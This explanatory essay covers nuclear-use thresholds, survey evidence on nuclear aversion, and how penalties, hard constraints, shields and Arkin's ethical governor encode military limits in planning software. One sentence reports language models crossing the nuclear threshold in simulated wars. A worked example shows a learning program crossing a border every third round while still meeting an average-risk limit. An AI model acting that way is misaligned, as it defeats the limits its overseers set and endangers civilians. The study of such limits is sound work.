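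T. V. Paul, another political scientist, prefers to call non-use a tradition, which leaders keep partly to protect their reputations and might break in an extreme case. His term seems closer to how governments behave, since nuclear powers draw up plans for using nuclear weapons and sometimes threaten to use them. Schelling's threshold depends even less on moral feeling. It is like the convention of driving on one side of the road, which drivers follow because they expect everyone else to.

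Governments can also weaken or strengthen such a threshold. Schelling suggested that a state wanting more freedom to use nuclear weapons could make them seem ordinary by using nuclear explosives to move earth, and that a state wanting to preserve the distinction could negotiate a test ban.

### Kahn's ladder

Herman Kahn, a physicist who became a strategist at RAND, combined the two views in *On Escalation* (1965). He arranged 44 steps, or rungs, from a minor crisis to uncontrolled nuclear war, and divided them with six firebreaks.

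| Rungs | Kahn's name for the group | Example | Firebreak above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Subcrisis manoeuvring | Formal declarations | Don't rock the boat |
| 4–9 | Traditional crises | Show of force | Nuclear war is unthinkable |
| 10–20 | Intense crises | Large conventional war | No nuclear use |
| 21–25 | Bizarre crises | Local nuclear war | Central sanctuary |
| 26–31 | Exemplary central attacks | A demonstration attack on the enemy's homeland | Central war |
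| 32–38 | Military central wars | Attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces | City targeting |
| 39–44 | Civilian central wars | "Spasm" war | None |

Kahn did not expect governments to climb his escalation ladder one rung at a time, and he thought they could also climb down. The ladder ranks acts by more than the damage they do. Attacking the "central sanctuary," the homelands of the two superpowers, crosses one of its thresholds, so one small demonstration shot over Soviet territory ranks above a far bloodier nuclear battle elsewhere.

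Rung 15 of Kahn's escalation ladder, "barely nuclear war", is below the "no nuclear use" firebreak. It covers an accidental or unauthorised nuclear explosion, or a deliberate one that a government passes off as an accident. Kahn evidently thought both sides might agree to overlook such an event. The same explosion could therefore fall on either side of the threshold, depending on what the enemy believed about the intention behind it.

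### Does the public hold a taboo or a preference?

In *Atomic Aversion*, Press, Sagan and Valentino (2013) gave Americans a scenario in which al-Qaeda was building a nuclear weapon in a remote laboratory in Syria. Respondents chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike that would kill about the same number of civilians. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about a fifth preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, about half did. Press and colleagues concluded that the public has only a weak aversion to nuclear weapons.

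Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino raised the number of civilian deaths in a 2017 experiment. In their scenario, Iran started a war, and the United States could either continue a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city. About 60 per cent of respondents would have approved of the bombing even if it killed two million civilians. Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery reran the experiment in 2020 with added questions about the laws of war, and found that norms against targeting civilians significantly reduced support for the bombing.

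People do not seem to be more shocked by a foreign country's nuclear attack than by their own government's. Schwartz (2024) notes that NSC 68, a 1950 American policy paper, had predicted a proportionately worse reaction abroad, even among allies. But Lawfare describes survey experiments in the United States and India in which between 37 and 54 per cent of respondents supported nuclear use even when a foreign country carried out the attack. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so respondents had little reason to fear nuclear retaliation.

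Aversion to nuclear strikes was much stronger in a newer experiment with nuclear-armed enemies. In *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults about strikes on a Chinese or Russian munitions factory during a conflict with Japan. Each person saw ten pairs of strikes, rated every strike and chose one from each pair. The weapon, the chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and the expected deaths ("some", "many" or "a massive amount") varied at random. When a nuclear strike was more likely to succeed than the non-nuclear alternative, respondents still chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

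The effects on approval, measured on a five-point scale, allow a comparison between the kind of weapon and the harm it does.

| Change to the strike | Effect on approval |
|---|---|
| Nuclear instead of conventional | −0.91 |
| Biological instead of conventional | −0.76 |
| Chemical instead of conventional | −0.73 |
| Cluster munitions instead of conventional | −0.24 |
| "A massive amount" of deaths instead of "some" | −0.57 |
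| 95% chance of success instead of 65% | +0.18 |

Allison and colleagues call casualties the strongest influence on support, but on these figures, switching to a nuclear weapon reduced approval more than the largest increase in deaths did. The public also seems to set nuclear, chemical and biological weapons apart from the rest, not nuclear weapons alone. However, the experiment may not have held damage constant, because someone who reads that a nuclear strike will kill "a massive amount" of people may picture far more deaths than for a conventional strike described in the same words.

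Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco's study of Russians partly avoids that problem. Respondents would not support even a demonstration explosion in an unpopulated area, so their aversion did not depend only on expected deaths.

Together, the surveys suggest an often strong preference against nuclear use rather than an absolute taboo, because the preference gives way when the military gain is large enough. The surveys weaken Tannenwald's theory much more than Schelling's. Press and colleagues found that Americans who opposed nuclear use mainly feared setting a precedent that other states might follow against the United States or its allies, which was Schelling's reason for keeping the threshold. Survey respondents also bear no responsibility for the result, while leaders who did bear it have refrained from nuclear attack since 1945.

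### Is cyberattack a separate level?

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked in 2019 whether Americans react to the damage an attack does or to the means it uses. Slides by Schneider (2018) describe a survey experiment with nine versions of an attack on an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. Respondents said whether they supported air strikes in return. Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation against a cyberattack than against a physical attack with the same effects, which suggests that the public puts cyberattacks on a lower level.

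This matters for a government that responds in proportion to the damage it has suffered. Farrell and Glaser (2018) describe the worry that answering a cyberattack with bombs could be a dangerous escalation, even if the bombs did no more harm than the cyberattack.

Later studies weaken the case for this threshold. *Responding to uncertainty* (2023) reports high support for retaliation whatever the scale of an attack. The largest influence was how covert the attack was, measured by how certain people were about who did it and when they found out. Real cyberattacks are often hard to trace, so some of the restraint in responding to them may come from doubt about who did it. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave in which damage did matter, though unevenly. Respondents thought that billions of dollars in losses warranted about the same retaliation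 as several deaths. People may also judge their own side's cyberattacks differently from the enemy's. In the experiment by Allison and colleagues, where the United States was the attacker, approval for cyber strikes was only 0.06 points higher than for conventional ones, a difference that could be chance.

### Putting a threshold into a planner

Suppose a planner compares two ways to destroy a bunker worth 100 points, and subtracts one point for each ton of explosive yield as a rough measure of damage. An 11-ton conventional bomb has a 60 per cent chance of success and scores 49. A 20-ton nuclear warhead has a 75 per cent chance and scores 55. The planner recommends the warhead because it scores six points higher, even though using it would start a nuclear war.

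Its designers could prevent this in three ways. They could label weapons by category and exclude every nuclear one, whatever its yield. They could set a large penalty for crossing the threshold. Or they could require separate approval, so that nuclear options never appear in the ordinary ranking and staff examine them only when a named leader asks.

The penalty is the hardest to set. If a general nuclear war would do 100,000 points of harm, the conventional bomb is the better choice whenever the nuclear warhead adds more than a 6 in 100,000 chance of causing one. Nobody can measure a probability that small. The only two nuclear attacks in history came before the tradition of non-use existed, so they show little about how an enemy would react if it were broken. A category combined with separate approval keeps that guess out of the score, though leaders would still have to judge the risk if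 they ever asked for nuclear options.

More data on blast and casualties would not solve the problem. A program that knows only the physical effects of weapons has to predict the same enemy response to any two weapons with identical effects, even if one is conventional and the other nuclear. If the enemy would ignore the conventional weapon but answer the nuclear one with nuclear weapons, at least one prediction must be wrong. Radiation does not reliably distinguish the two kinds of weapon, because conventional bombs that hit a nuclear reactor could release far more of it than a small nuclear weapon such as the Davy Crockett.

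A program can learn the convention from records of how governments have behaved and from what people have written. Language models have been trained on a great deal of this material, but some have identified the nuclear threshold in simulated wars and then crossed it.

The label also has to cover more than the planner's own weapons. A conventional strike on a radar that warns the enemy of incoming missiles may kill only a few people, but the enemy could take it for the start of a nuclear attack. The planner should therefore send that target for separate approval too.

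## What is the difference between forbidding an action and pricing it?

Pricing an action means attaching a penalty to it, while forbidding it means making it a hard constraint. The two methods often produce the same plan, so the difference is easiest to see in a close case.

Plan A keeps every strike inside the border, gains 40 points and carries a 1 per cent risk of a wider war. Plan B strikes depots across the border, gains 70 points and carries a 4 per cent risk. A planner that prices actions multiplies each risk by the penalty for a wider war and subtracts the result from the gain.

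| Cost of a wider war | B's risk | A's score | B's score | Choice by score | Choice if crossing is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 4% | 32 | 38 | B | A |
| 1,000 | 4% | 30 | 30 | Tie | A |
| 1,500 | 4% | 25 | 10 | A | A |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 40 | B | A |

No one can say whether a wider war would be 800 or 1,500 times as bad as losing a point of military gain, or measure its risk to the nearest percentage point. In July 1965 three American agencies could not agree whether Chinese aircraft were likely or unlikely to join the war over North Vietnam. Yet small differences in these estimates decide whether the priced planner crosses the border. Under the ban, the planner makes the same choice in every row, and would do so even if B gained 7,000 points.

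### Penalties and shadow prices

In general, a planner with a penalty looks for the plan *x* that maximizes *f*(*x*) − *λr*(*x*), where *f*(*x*) is the plan's gain, *r*(*x*) is its risk of a wider war, and *λ* (lambda) is the price of that risk, which in the example is the cost of the war. This guarantees that the chosen plan is the best one at that price, but it doesn't limit the risk. The planner will choose a plan with an even chance of starting a wider war if the gain is large enough.

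Constrained optimisation limits risk directly. The planner chooses the plan with the highest *f*(*x*) among those with *r*(*x*) ≤ *b*, where *b* is the largest acceptable risk. With *b* at 2 per cent, it chooses A over B however much B would gain. This guarantee depends on the accuracy of the risk estimate. If someone revises B's estimated risk to 1.9 per cent, the limit no longer excludes B.

Mathematicians often solve such a problem by turning the limit back into a price. *Lagrangian Methods for Constrained Optimization* sets out the usual method, which combines the gain and the limit in one expression. In the letters used here, it is

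*L*(*x*, *λ*) = *f*(*x*) + *λ*(*b* − *r*(*x*)).

The right value of *λ* keeps the planner within the limit without a separate check. Lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London call this value a shadow price. It measures how much the best achievable result would improve if the limit were one unit looser.

Suppose the planner in the example chooses again each week and must keep the average risk at or below 2 per cent. It does best by choosing B one week in three, for an average gain of 50. If the limit rises to 3 per cent, it can choose B two weeks in three and gain 60. One extra percentage point of risk adds 10 points of gain, so the shadow price is 1,000 for a 100 per cent risk of war. This is the same cost at which the two plans tied. A government that chose the 2 per cent limit has in effect put that price on a wider war, perhaps without meaning to.

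### Why a limit on average cost is not a prohibition

Much of the research on keeping learning software within limits uses the constrained Markov decision process. It models a program that acts repeatedly, where the chance of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the problem as

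maximise E[*R*(*τ*)] subject to E[*C*(*τ*)] ≤ *κ*.

Here *τ* (tau) is one complete run of events, such as a campaign. *R*(*τ*) is the total reward in that run, and *C*(*τ*) is the total cost. For a border rule, the cost could be one point per crossing. E is the average over all the runs the program's policy might produce, and *κ* (kappa) is the limit on average cost. *SGPC* (2026) uses the same structure but gives less weight to later rewards and costs.

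If *κ* is 1, a program may cross the border once in every campaign, or 20 times in one campaign out of 20 and never in the others, because both average one crossing per campaign. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates this weakness with an industrial process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The method provides "only statistical safety guarantees", because it limits the average breach over many runs but does not rule out a breach in any one of them. That may suit a factory that makes thousands of batches, but if one campaign starts a war with a great power, a government cannot make up for it by avoiding war in the others.

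Setting *κ* to zero produces a prohibition in theory, because a cost that can never be negative averages zero only when the chance of any crossing is zero. But testing cannot show that the chance is zero. If 300 simulated campaigns pass without a crossing, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 1 per cent.

Some researchers replace the ordinary average with the average of the worst cases, called conditional value at risk, which *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) mentions as an alternative. If one campaign in a hundred contains a single crossing, the average cost is 0.01, but the average over the worst 5 per cent of campaigns is 0.2. This gives rare disasters more weight but still allows some. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires *h*(*s*) ≤ 0 at every step, where *s* is the current situation and *h* is positive whenever that situation breaks the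 limit. This is a true prohibition, but the paper's model assumes that each action in a given situation has only one possible result, which is rarely true in war.

### Chance constraints, priorities and shields

A chance constraint caps the probability that a campaign crosses a limit at least once, instead of the average number of crossings. It can be written P(crossing) ≤ *δ*, where P(crossing) is that probability and *δ* (delta) is the highest value allowed. With a *δ* of 5 per cent, a campaign has at least a 95 per cent chance of no crossing, if the probabilities are right.

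The probability estimates may be wrong, so *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) judges a policy by the worst case within a range of probabilities. If experts put B's risk of a wider war anywhere from 2 to 6 per cent, B meets a 5 per cent limit on the middle estimate but fails on the worst one. This method protects against errors only if the experts make the range wide enough to include the true probability.

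Lexicographic ordering ranks plans the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. A plan with scores (*x*₁, *y*₁) beats one with scores (*x*₂, *y*₂) if *x*₁ > *x*₂, or if *x*₁ = *x*₂ and *y*₁ > *y*₂. Let *x* be 0 for a plan that respects the border and −1 for one that crosses it, and let *y* be the gain. A plan that respects the border then beats any plan that crosses it, however large the gain from crossing. Unlike a hard constraint, the ordering still selects a plan when every plan crosses the border.

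The ordering goes wrong if its first goal is a matter of degree. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) points out that the smallest improvement in the first goal outweighs any improvement in the second. If doing nothing carried a 0.99 per cent risk of a wider war and Plan A carried a 1 per cent risk, a planner that put safety first would do nothing and give up all 40 points. One repair is to treat all risks below some threshold as equal, but that brings back the problem of choosing the threshold.

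Ranking goals in strict order is much simpler to describe than to make software learn. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their learning methods converge on policies that put the goals in the right order. But Tercan and Prabhu (2024), in *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, describe the few earlier methods as heuristics without theoretical guarantees, and report that some had trouble reaching their goal at all.

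A shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action and blocks those that break a rule. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues built shields automatically from rules written in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, such as "never strike across the border before the government has given permission". A shield can act before the learning program chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by correcting an unsafe choice. In the two-plan example, a shield of the first kind would remove B before the planner ranked the plans.

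A good shield also blocks actions that would make a later violation unavoidable. For example, it should stop an aircraft from taking off on a route that will leave it too little fuel to land anywhere but across the border. To do this, the shield needs a model of what each action leads to. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that most shields rely on exact probabilities, which their designers seldom know. Their own shield uses ranges of probabilities instead. Within such a model, it allows every safe policy and no unsafe one. But they count a policy as safe if it is likely enough to keep the rule, so an allowed policy may still break the rule occasionally.

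### How well do learned limits hold?

Software that learns within a limit often also learns a price for exceeding it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes *λ* as a "learned price of constraint violation" that rises when the program exceeds its limit and falls when the program is cautious. *λ* always adjusts late, because it responds to what the program has already done.

Suppose that, for the two plans, the limit on average risk is 2 per cent and the price starts at 800. After each round of training, the price rises by 150 for every percentage point of average risk above the limit, or falls by 150 for every point below it.

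| Round | Price | Plan chosen | Risk | Next price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 800 | B | 4% | 1,100 |
| 2 | 1,100 | A | 1% | 950 |
| 3 | 950 | B | 4% | 1,250 |
| 4 | 1,250 | A | 1% | 1,100 |
| 5 | 1,100 | A | 1% | 950 |
| 6 | 950 | B | 4% | 1,250 |

From the third round on, the program repeats the sequence B, A, A. Its average risk is exactly 2 per cent, so it meets the limit even though it crosses the border every third round. If the designers stop training and freeze the price at 950, the program will choose B every time.

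Researchers report the same trouble in real training. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes programs that swing between breaking their limits and becoming far too cautious. Methods that learn a separate price for each situation can make the swings worse, and can wrongly penalise safe situations that resemble dangerous ones. To counter this, the paper adds a penalty that reacts immediately to a violation. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) also reduces the swings, using a technique from control engineering. That method was tested only in simulation, with real robots and safety-critical systems left to future work.

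*Deep Reinforcement Learning* also covers constrained policy optimisation, which tries to keep each update within the limit. It lists "near-constraint satisfaction" as the method's strength, which would be good enough for many engineering limits but not for a ban on crossing a border. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) addresses a deeper difficulty, which is that the program must keep to the limit in the real world without fully knowing how that world works.

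The results are a reason not to rely on training alone for a limit that a separate check could enforce, but they do not favour a fixed penalty. *Position* (2025) urges deep learning researchers to use constraints instead, and plans A and B suggest one reason. A designer who wants an average risk of 2 per cent cannot get it from any fixed penalty, because the planner always chooses B when the penalty is below 1,000 and always chooses A when it is above.

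### Nozick's side constraints

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick gave the classic account of a prohibition that no gain outweighs, which he called a side constraint. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, you may not kill one innocent person even if that is the only way to stop someone else from killing three. The constraint restricts what you may do in pursuit of any goal, including reducing the number of killings.

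The distinction matters for how designers write a limit. A planner told to minimise border crossings might propose a raid across the border to destroy a radio beacon that was leading its own pilots over it, because one crossing could prevent five. A planner with a side constraint against crossing the border could not propose the raid, though it could suggest jamming the beacon from its own territory.

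Nozick thought that using one person for the benefit of others fails to respect that person's separate life. This moral argument does not apply to political limits such as borders, which a government may keep or lift as it sees fit. Planners can still use the form of his rule without his reasons for it.

Nozick also compared two ways of protecting a right, which lawyers call property rules and liability rules. A property rule requires other people to get the owner's consent, while a liability rule lets them go ahead without it if they pay compensation. A planner's penalty is weaker than either, because the planner only subtracts points from its own score and nobody is compensated. Nozick himself allowed some violations of rights in return for compensation, and he left open whether rights may be violated to avoid "catastrophic moral horror", which puts him close to threshold deontology.

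### Two hundred small risks

Side constraints are clearest when people know what their actions will do, but *Duty and Doubt* notes that soldiers often make life-and-death decisions without knowing who will die or whether those people are combatants. Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, argue that absolute rules face problems under such uncertainty.

In their best-known case, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* presents it, two skiers are heading down a mountain along different paths. Each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless you shoot the skier first. Your moral rule permits killing a deliberate attacker but absolutely forbids killing someone who poses a threat innocently, and you can't tell which these skiers are. Suppose you may shoot if the chance of innocence is below 10 per cent,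 and for each skier it is 8 per cent. You may then shoot either one. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is about 15 per cent, so shooting both seems forbidden. It would be odd if you were allowed to shoot them with two bullets but not with one that hit both.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three ways to apply an absolute rule to a risky act and finds a problem with each. All three problems arise in an air campaign of 200 strikes on targets inside a border, where each strike independently has a 1 per cent chance of hitting something on the other side.

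Suppose each of 200 strikes has a 1 per cent chance of landing a bomb across the border. If the rule forbids any risk of a violation, it forbids all 200 strikes, along with almost everything else an air force does near a border. If it forbids only certain violations, it permits every strike and almost never applies. If it forbids risks above a threshold of, say, 2 per cent, it also permits every strike. But if all 200 go ahead, the chance that at least one bomb lands across the border is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87 per cent, and the average number of violations is two.

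The obvious fix is to apply the threshold to the whole campaign. With a limit of 10 per cent, the commander can order ten strikes, which together carry a risk of 9.6 per cent, but not an eleventh, though it is no riskier than the others. Huemer similarly objects that a jury which had already convicted one possibly innocent person would need stronger evidence against the next defendant, which seems unfair. And if 20 squadrons each had their own 10 per cent allowance, all 200 strikes could go ahead after all.

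This objection is weaker for a political limit than for a jury, because defendants are owed a consistent standard of proof and targets are not owed consistent treatment. A neighbouring country's reaction also depends on the total number of mistaken attacks. China and the Soviet Union let a few mistaken American attacks pass in 1950, but might have reacted differently to fifty. It therefore makes sense to set a single allowance of risk for the whole campaign, shared by every squadron. This would be demanding, since holding the total risk to 1 per cent over 200 strikes requires a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for each strike.

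Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, discusses the proposal to ignore very small chances of breaking a duty. Ignoring them would make absolute rules usable for everyday risks, but a planner could make almost any risk small enough to ignore by dividing the campaign into enough pieces.

Other philosophers have proposed limiting the risk to each individual instead of the total. Huemer responds with the example of a soldier who can end a just war in three ways. He can shoot one man who has a 10.1 per cent chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building where there is a 10 per cent chance that all 500 occupants are innocent. Or he can have a computer pick one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. A rule that no individual may face a risk above 10 per cent would forbid shooting the one man but permit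 destroying the city.

Huemer concludes that the simplest solution is to give every reason a finite weight. If a violation that is sure to happen counts for *W*, one with probability *p* counts for *p* × *W*. The priced planner used this method on Plans A and B.

Some absolute rules are easier to defend in software than in ethics. Huemer considers a rule against intentionally harming innocent people, and reports the objection that people cannot be certain even of their own intentions. But a planner records the point each bomb is meant to hit. We can therefore check whether each of the 200 strikes obeys a rule against aiming across the border, and a separate limit can cover the risk of stray bombs. Some uncertainty remains because the map may misplace the border.

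### The case for prices

Every limit implies a price. A government that chooses A over B acts as though the price of a wider war is more than 1,000 points. If B gained 700 points and the government still refused it, the implied price would be more than 22,000. Defenders of pricing call this inconsistent. They say the government should decide how bad a wider war would be and use that figure everywhere, which would bring more military gain for the same total risk.

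The arithmetic correctly shows what is lost by keeping the limit in each case, but it leaves out why the government adopted the limit. As Schelling argued, a border is a useful stopping place because the enemy expects the other side to stop there every time. A planner could in principle add the loss of that expectation to B's price, but that would require another number that nobody knows.

Strict limits can also leave no acceptable plan. If floods made Plan A impossible, a planner with a hard constraint would reject Plan B and return nothing, while a planner with prices would still offer its best remaining option. Including doing nothing as a plan partly solves this, since it crosses no border. But doing nothing can still exceed a limit on risk. If the highest acceptable risk of a wider war were 0.5 per cent and doing nothing carried a risk of 0.99 per cent, the planner would have to reject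 that too.

When no plan meets a limit, engineers commonly let the software exceed it slightly for a penalty, which turns the constraint back into a price. For a political limit, the planner should instead report that no plan meets it. Leaders need to know this to decide whether to lift the limit, and they may prefer to change the objective instead.

Finally, rules can conflict. In *The First Law of Robotics*, Weld and Etzioni (1994) asked how a planning program should resolve conflicts between its goals and the need to avoid harm. Pricing always gives the planner an answer. Pure prohibitions usually do too, because someone who is only forbidden to kill can obey by not killing, as the notes on Nozick for Pomona College's *Philosophy 33* explain. Conflicts come mainly from duties to act. For example, an order never to cross the border will conflict with an order always to protect a garrison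 as soon as the garrison's attackers fire from the other side.

Designers can avoid many of these clashes, but not all, by writing limits as prohibitions and treating duties as goals. An aircraft in flight cannot do nothing, and if it is short of fuel, the only runway within reach may be across the border. For such cases, designers can rank the rules in advance, with the law of war above any political limit.

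### The case for constraints

Estimates tend to be worst where the stakes are highest. An air force can learn from thousands of sorties how often its bombs miss, but no government fights enough wars with great powers to learn what starts them. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* describes how people reduce this kind of uncertainty to a single probability because they cannot think about all of it at once. B's 4 per cent could easily be such a figure, little more than an official's guess, yet in the calculation it looks as reliable as the bombing accuracy next to it.

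Limits rest on guesses too, since someone had to decide that crossing the border was too dangerous. But leaders can make that judgement once, before the campaign, with advice from people who do not want the raid. A planner that uses prices needs a new estimate for every plan, often from the staff who proposed it. When designers cannot avoid using a probability, they can take the worst case in a range, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues do.

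Officers who want the raid can also inflate its estimated gain. At a price of 1,500, Plan B loses to Plan A by 15 points, so raising B's estimated gain from 70 to more than 85 would put it ahead. The ranking can go wrong even if everyone is honest. Suppose 300 plans are equally good, and the estimates of their gains have independent errors with a standard deviation of 10 points. The top-ranked plan will typically look almost 30 points better than it is, because the planner picks the plan with the largest overestimate. An error of that size would more than cancel B's 15-point disadvantage. A ban on crossing the border rules out the plans that cross it, however high their estimated gains.

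A cap on gains would keep a price from being outweighed in much the same way. The encyclopedia's entry on uncertainty describes a version in which saving lives is never worth more than 100, however many are saved, and killing an innocent person counts as −1,000. No number of lives saved could then justify a certain killing, although a large enough number could justify up to a 10 per cent risk of one. A planner that capped gains at 100 and subtracted 1,000 for crossing the border would never cross it deliberately. But it would also rate a plan that won the war no higher than any other plan that reached the cap.

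Constraints that depend on estimates share this weakness. A planner searching for the best plan with a risk below 2 per cent will tend to find plans whose risk is underestimated. The problem is much smaller when the limit concerns something a separate program can check directly, such as the position of an aim point or the type of weapon. Designers should therefore state political limits in those terms wherever they can, and use probabilities and prices for the risks that remain among the permitted plans.

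## How have rules of engagement been turned into code?

The best-known attempt to put rules of engagement into a weapon's software is the ethical governor, which the roboticist Ronald Arkin designed at the Georgia Institute of Technology. The US Army Research Office funded the three-year project, which began in 2006. The governor is a separate component between an armed robot's control program and its weapons. It can block or alter attacks that the control program proposes, but it cannot propose any itself. Arkin took the name from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines running within safe limits.

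### How the governor decides

Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2012), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe each rule as a record with several fields. The fields state whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation, whether it comes from the law of war or from the rules of engagement, and whether it is currently active. Another field states the rule in formal logic. The rule that protects cultural property, for example, is

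TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

The robot may not fire when it has identified a target and the target is close to a protected site. Obligations come only from the rules of engagement, which name what the robot is to attack on a particular mission, such as enemy convoys.

Each proposed attack has to pass four tests:

1. The robot has identified the target with enough certainty.
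2. No active prohibition is true.
3. At least one obligation is true.
4. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the expected civilian harm within the level allowed for that target.

If an attack fails any of the four tests, the governor blocks it and reports the reason to the operator and the planning software. The governor also blocks an attack that no rule forbids unless an obligation calls for it. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009) argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that permission alone is inadequate, and that explicit obligations make it easier to say who is responsible for a killing. But rules of engagement mostly tell soldiers when they may fire, and soldiers can still hold back. The robot fires whenever an attack passes all four tests, so a government that wants restraint for political reasons has to write it into the system beforehand.

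The fourth test depends on how important the target is. In the prototype, each target had a level of military necessity from 1 to 5. A target at level 1 justified no collateral damage, one at level 2 justified a low amount, and one at level 5 justified a high amount. The software started with the most effective weapon and searched for release points from which it would destroy the target without breaking a prohibition. The software kept the point with the least expected harm, and tried a less effective weapon if that harm was too high.

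Prohibitions are hard constraints in this design, but the ceiling on civilian harm rises with the value of the target. An officer who increased a target's value from level 2 to level 5 would raise the ceiling without changing any rule.

### The simulated attacks

Arkin's team tested the governor in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. They used a drone whose control program tried to attack every enemy it identified. In one scenario, loosely modelled on a real event, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral inside an area where it had permission to fire. The designers had classed the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so the governor blocked the attack.

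In another scenario, an enemy convoy stood near a hospital, a full apartment building and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged either building. It then allowed an attack with a 500-pound bomb from a point that would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi. By the prototype's invented figures, the bomb had a 90 per cent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 per cent chance of destroying it and could hurt civilians within 20 feet. The search stopped at the first weapon with an acceptable release point, so it never checked whether the missile would have spared the taxi.

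Both scenarios tested only the logic, because the simulator identified whatever was in the drone's view. Arkin told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Defense Department meant to use the design.

### Who can overrule it

Before a mission, the operator has to read every obligation that authorises lethal force and its justification, and tick a box to accept each obligation. The operator also confirms that they have been trained in the prohibitions, and then gives a final authorisation.

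Arkin and colleagues follow Walzer on emergencies. The robot never sets aside the law of war, but a human commander facing an "imminent catastrophe" may do so after the software has warned of the consequences and the commander has accepted responsibility. Using this override would also send a message to military lawyers, which Arkin hoped would discourage illegal attacks. In the survey that Arkin (2009) reported to the Army in *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, 59 per cent of respondents thought an autonomous robot should be able to refuse an order it found unethical, but the override lets a human overrule such a refusal.

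The prototype stored the law of war separately from the rules for each mission, and required two people's permission to change the stored law. A self-imposed limit would fit well among the mission rules, where a government could switch it off without changing the law. The prototype's override goes further than political limits require, since it lets a commander break the law of war as well.

### The objections

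The governor depends on correct perception. If the robot mistakes a wedding party for a platoon, the attack can pass every test. Arkin and colleagues concede that reliable identification is beyond the state of the art in most situations, but they expect robots eventually to outperform soldiers because they will have more sensors and process data faster. Arkin's better argument is that a robot need not protect itself, so it can move closer to check a doubtful target, where a frightened soldier may shoot first. This would help only if the robot could detect its own uncertainty, and a wrong identification can come with a high certainty score.

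Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist, objects that there is no known metric a machine could use to determine when suffering is disproportionate. The law forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and the two have no common unit. Arkin replies that the governor examines more weapons and firing positions than a typical soldier would. This is a good answer about reducing harm, because a program can calculate that two expected deaths are fewer than five without any measure of the target's value. It doesn't establish whether two deaths are acceptable, which in the prototype depended on the designers' table of necessity levels.

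Critics also think the word "ethical" claims too much for a program that applies other people's rules. Some of the project's terms encourage this criticism, though its text makes more modest claims. The project's report to the Army promised an artificial "conscience", and a later component has a variable called guilt. But Arkin's team explain in a footnote that guilt means a number that changes the robot's behaviour, not a feeling. His original 2007 report, which Schneier excerpts in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, called the work "very preliminary and subject to major revision".

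The philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that no one could fairly bear responsibility for a war crime committed by a fully autonomous robot. In response, Arkin proposes recording who wrote each rule, who translated it into code and who accepted it for the mission, though his team admit that this will not solve every case. To keep the record meaningful, they allow machine learning in the ethical components only if people can inspect how it works. Some newer designs drop that restriction.

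### From attacks to plans

An AI planner needs rules that apply to whole courses of action as well as to single shots. In *Representing multi-national rules of engagement using ontologies and rules as constraints*, a Spanish team, Santos, de la Fuente Martin and colleagues (2015), tried to provide them with an ontology, a formal vocabulary of things and relationships from which a program can draw conclusions. They encoded the San Remo rules, a published menu of model rules of engagement, so that software could use them to refine a choice between courses of action. They tested whether the rules could be written in that form, but not whether officers from different countries would agree with the results, which matters because national rules differ and the manuals need interpretation.

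*Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (2022), by Brutzman, Blais and colleagues at the US Naval Postgraduate School, represents a robot's mission orders as a chart of goals. Each goal can have three kinds of arrow leading out of it, for success, final failure and a constraint. The robot follows the constraint arrow, to another goal or to a human commander, when it detects that continuing would break a rule. Before the robot leaves, a reasoning program can then try to prove that no path through the chart breaks a constraint. The group has run earlier versions of its mission software in underwater robots at sea, but the proofs cover only the chart and assume that the robot will detect an imminent breach.

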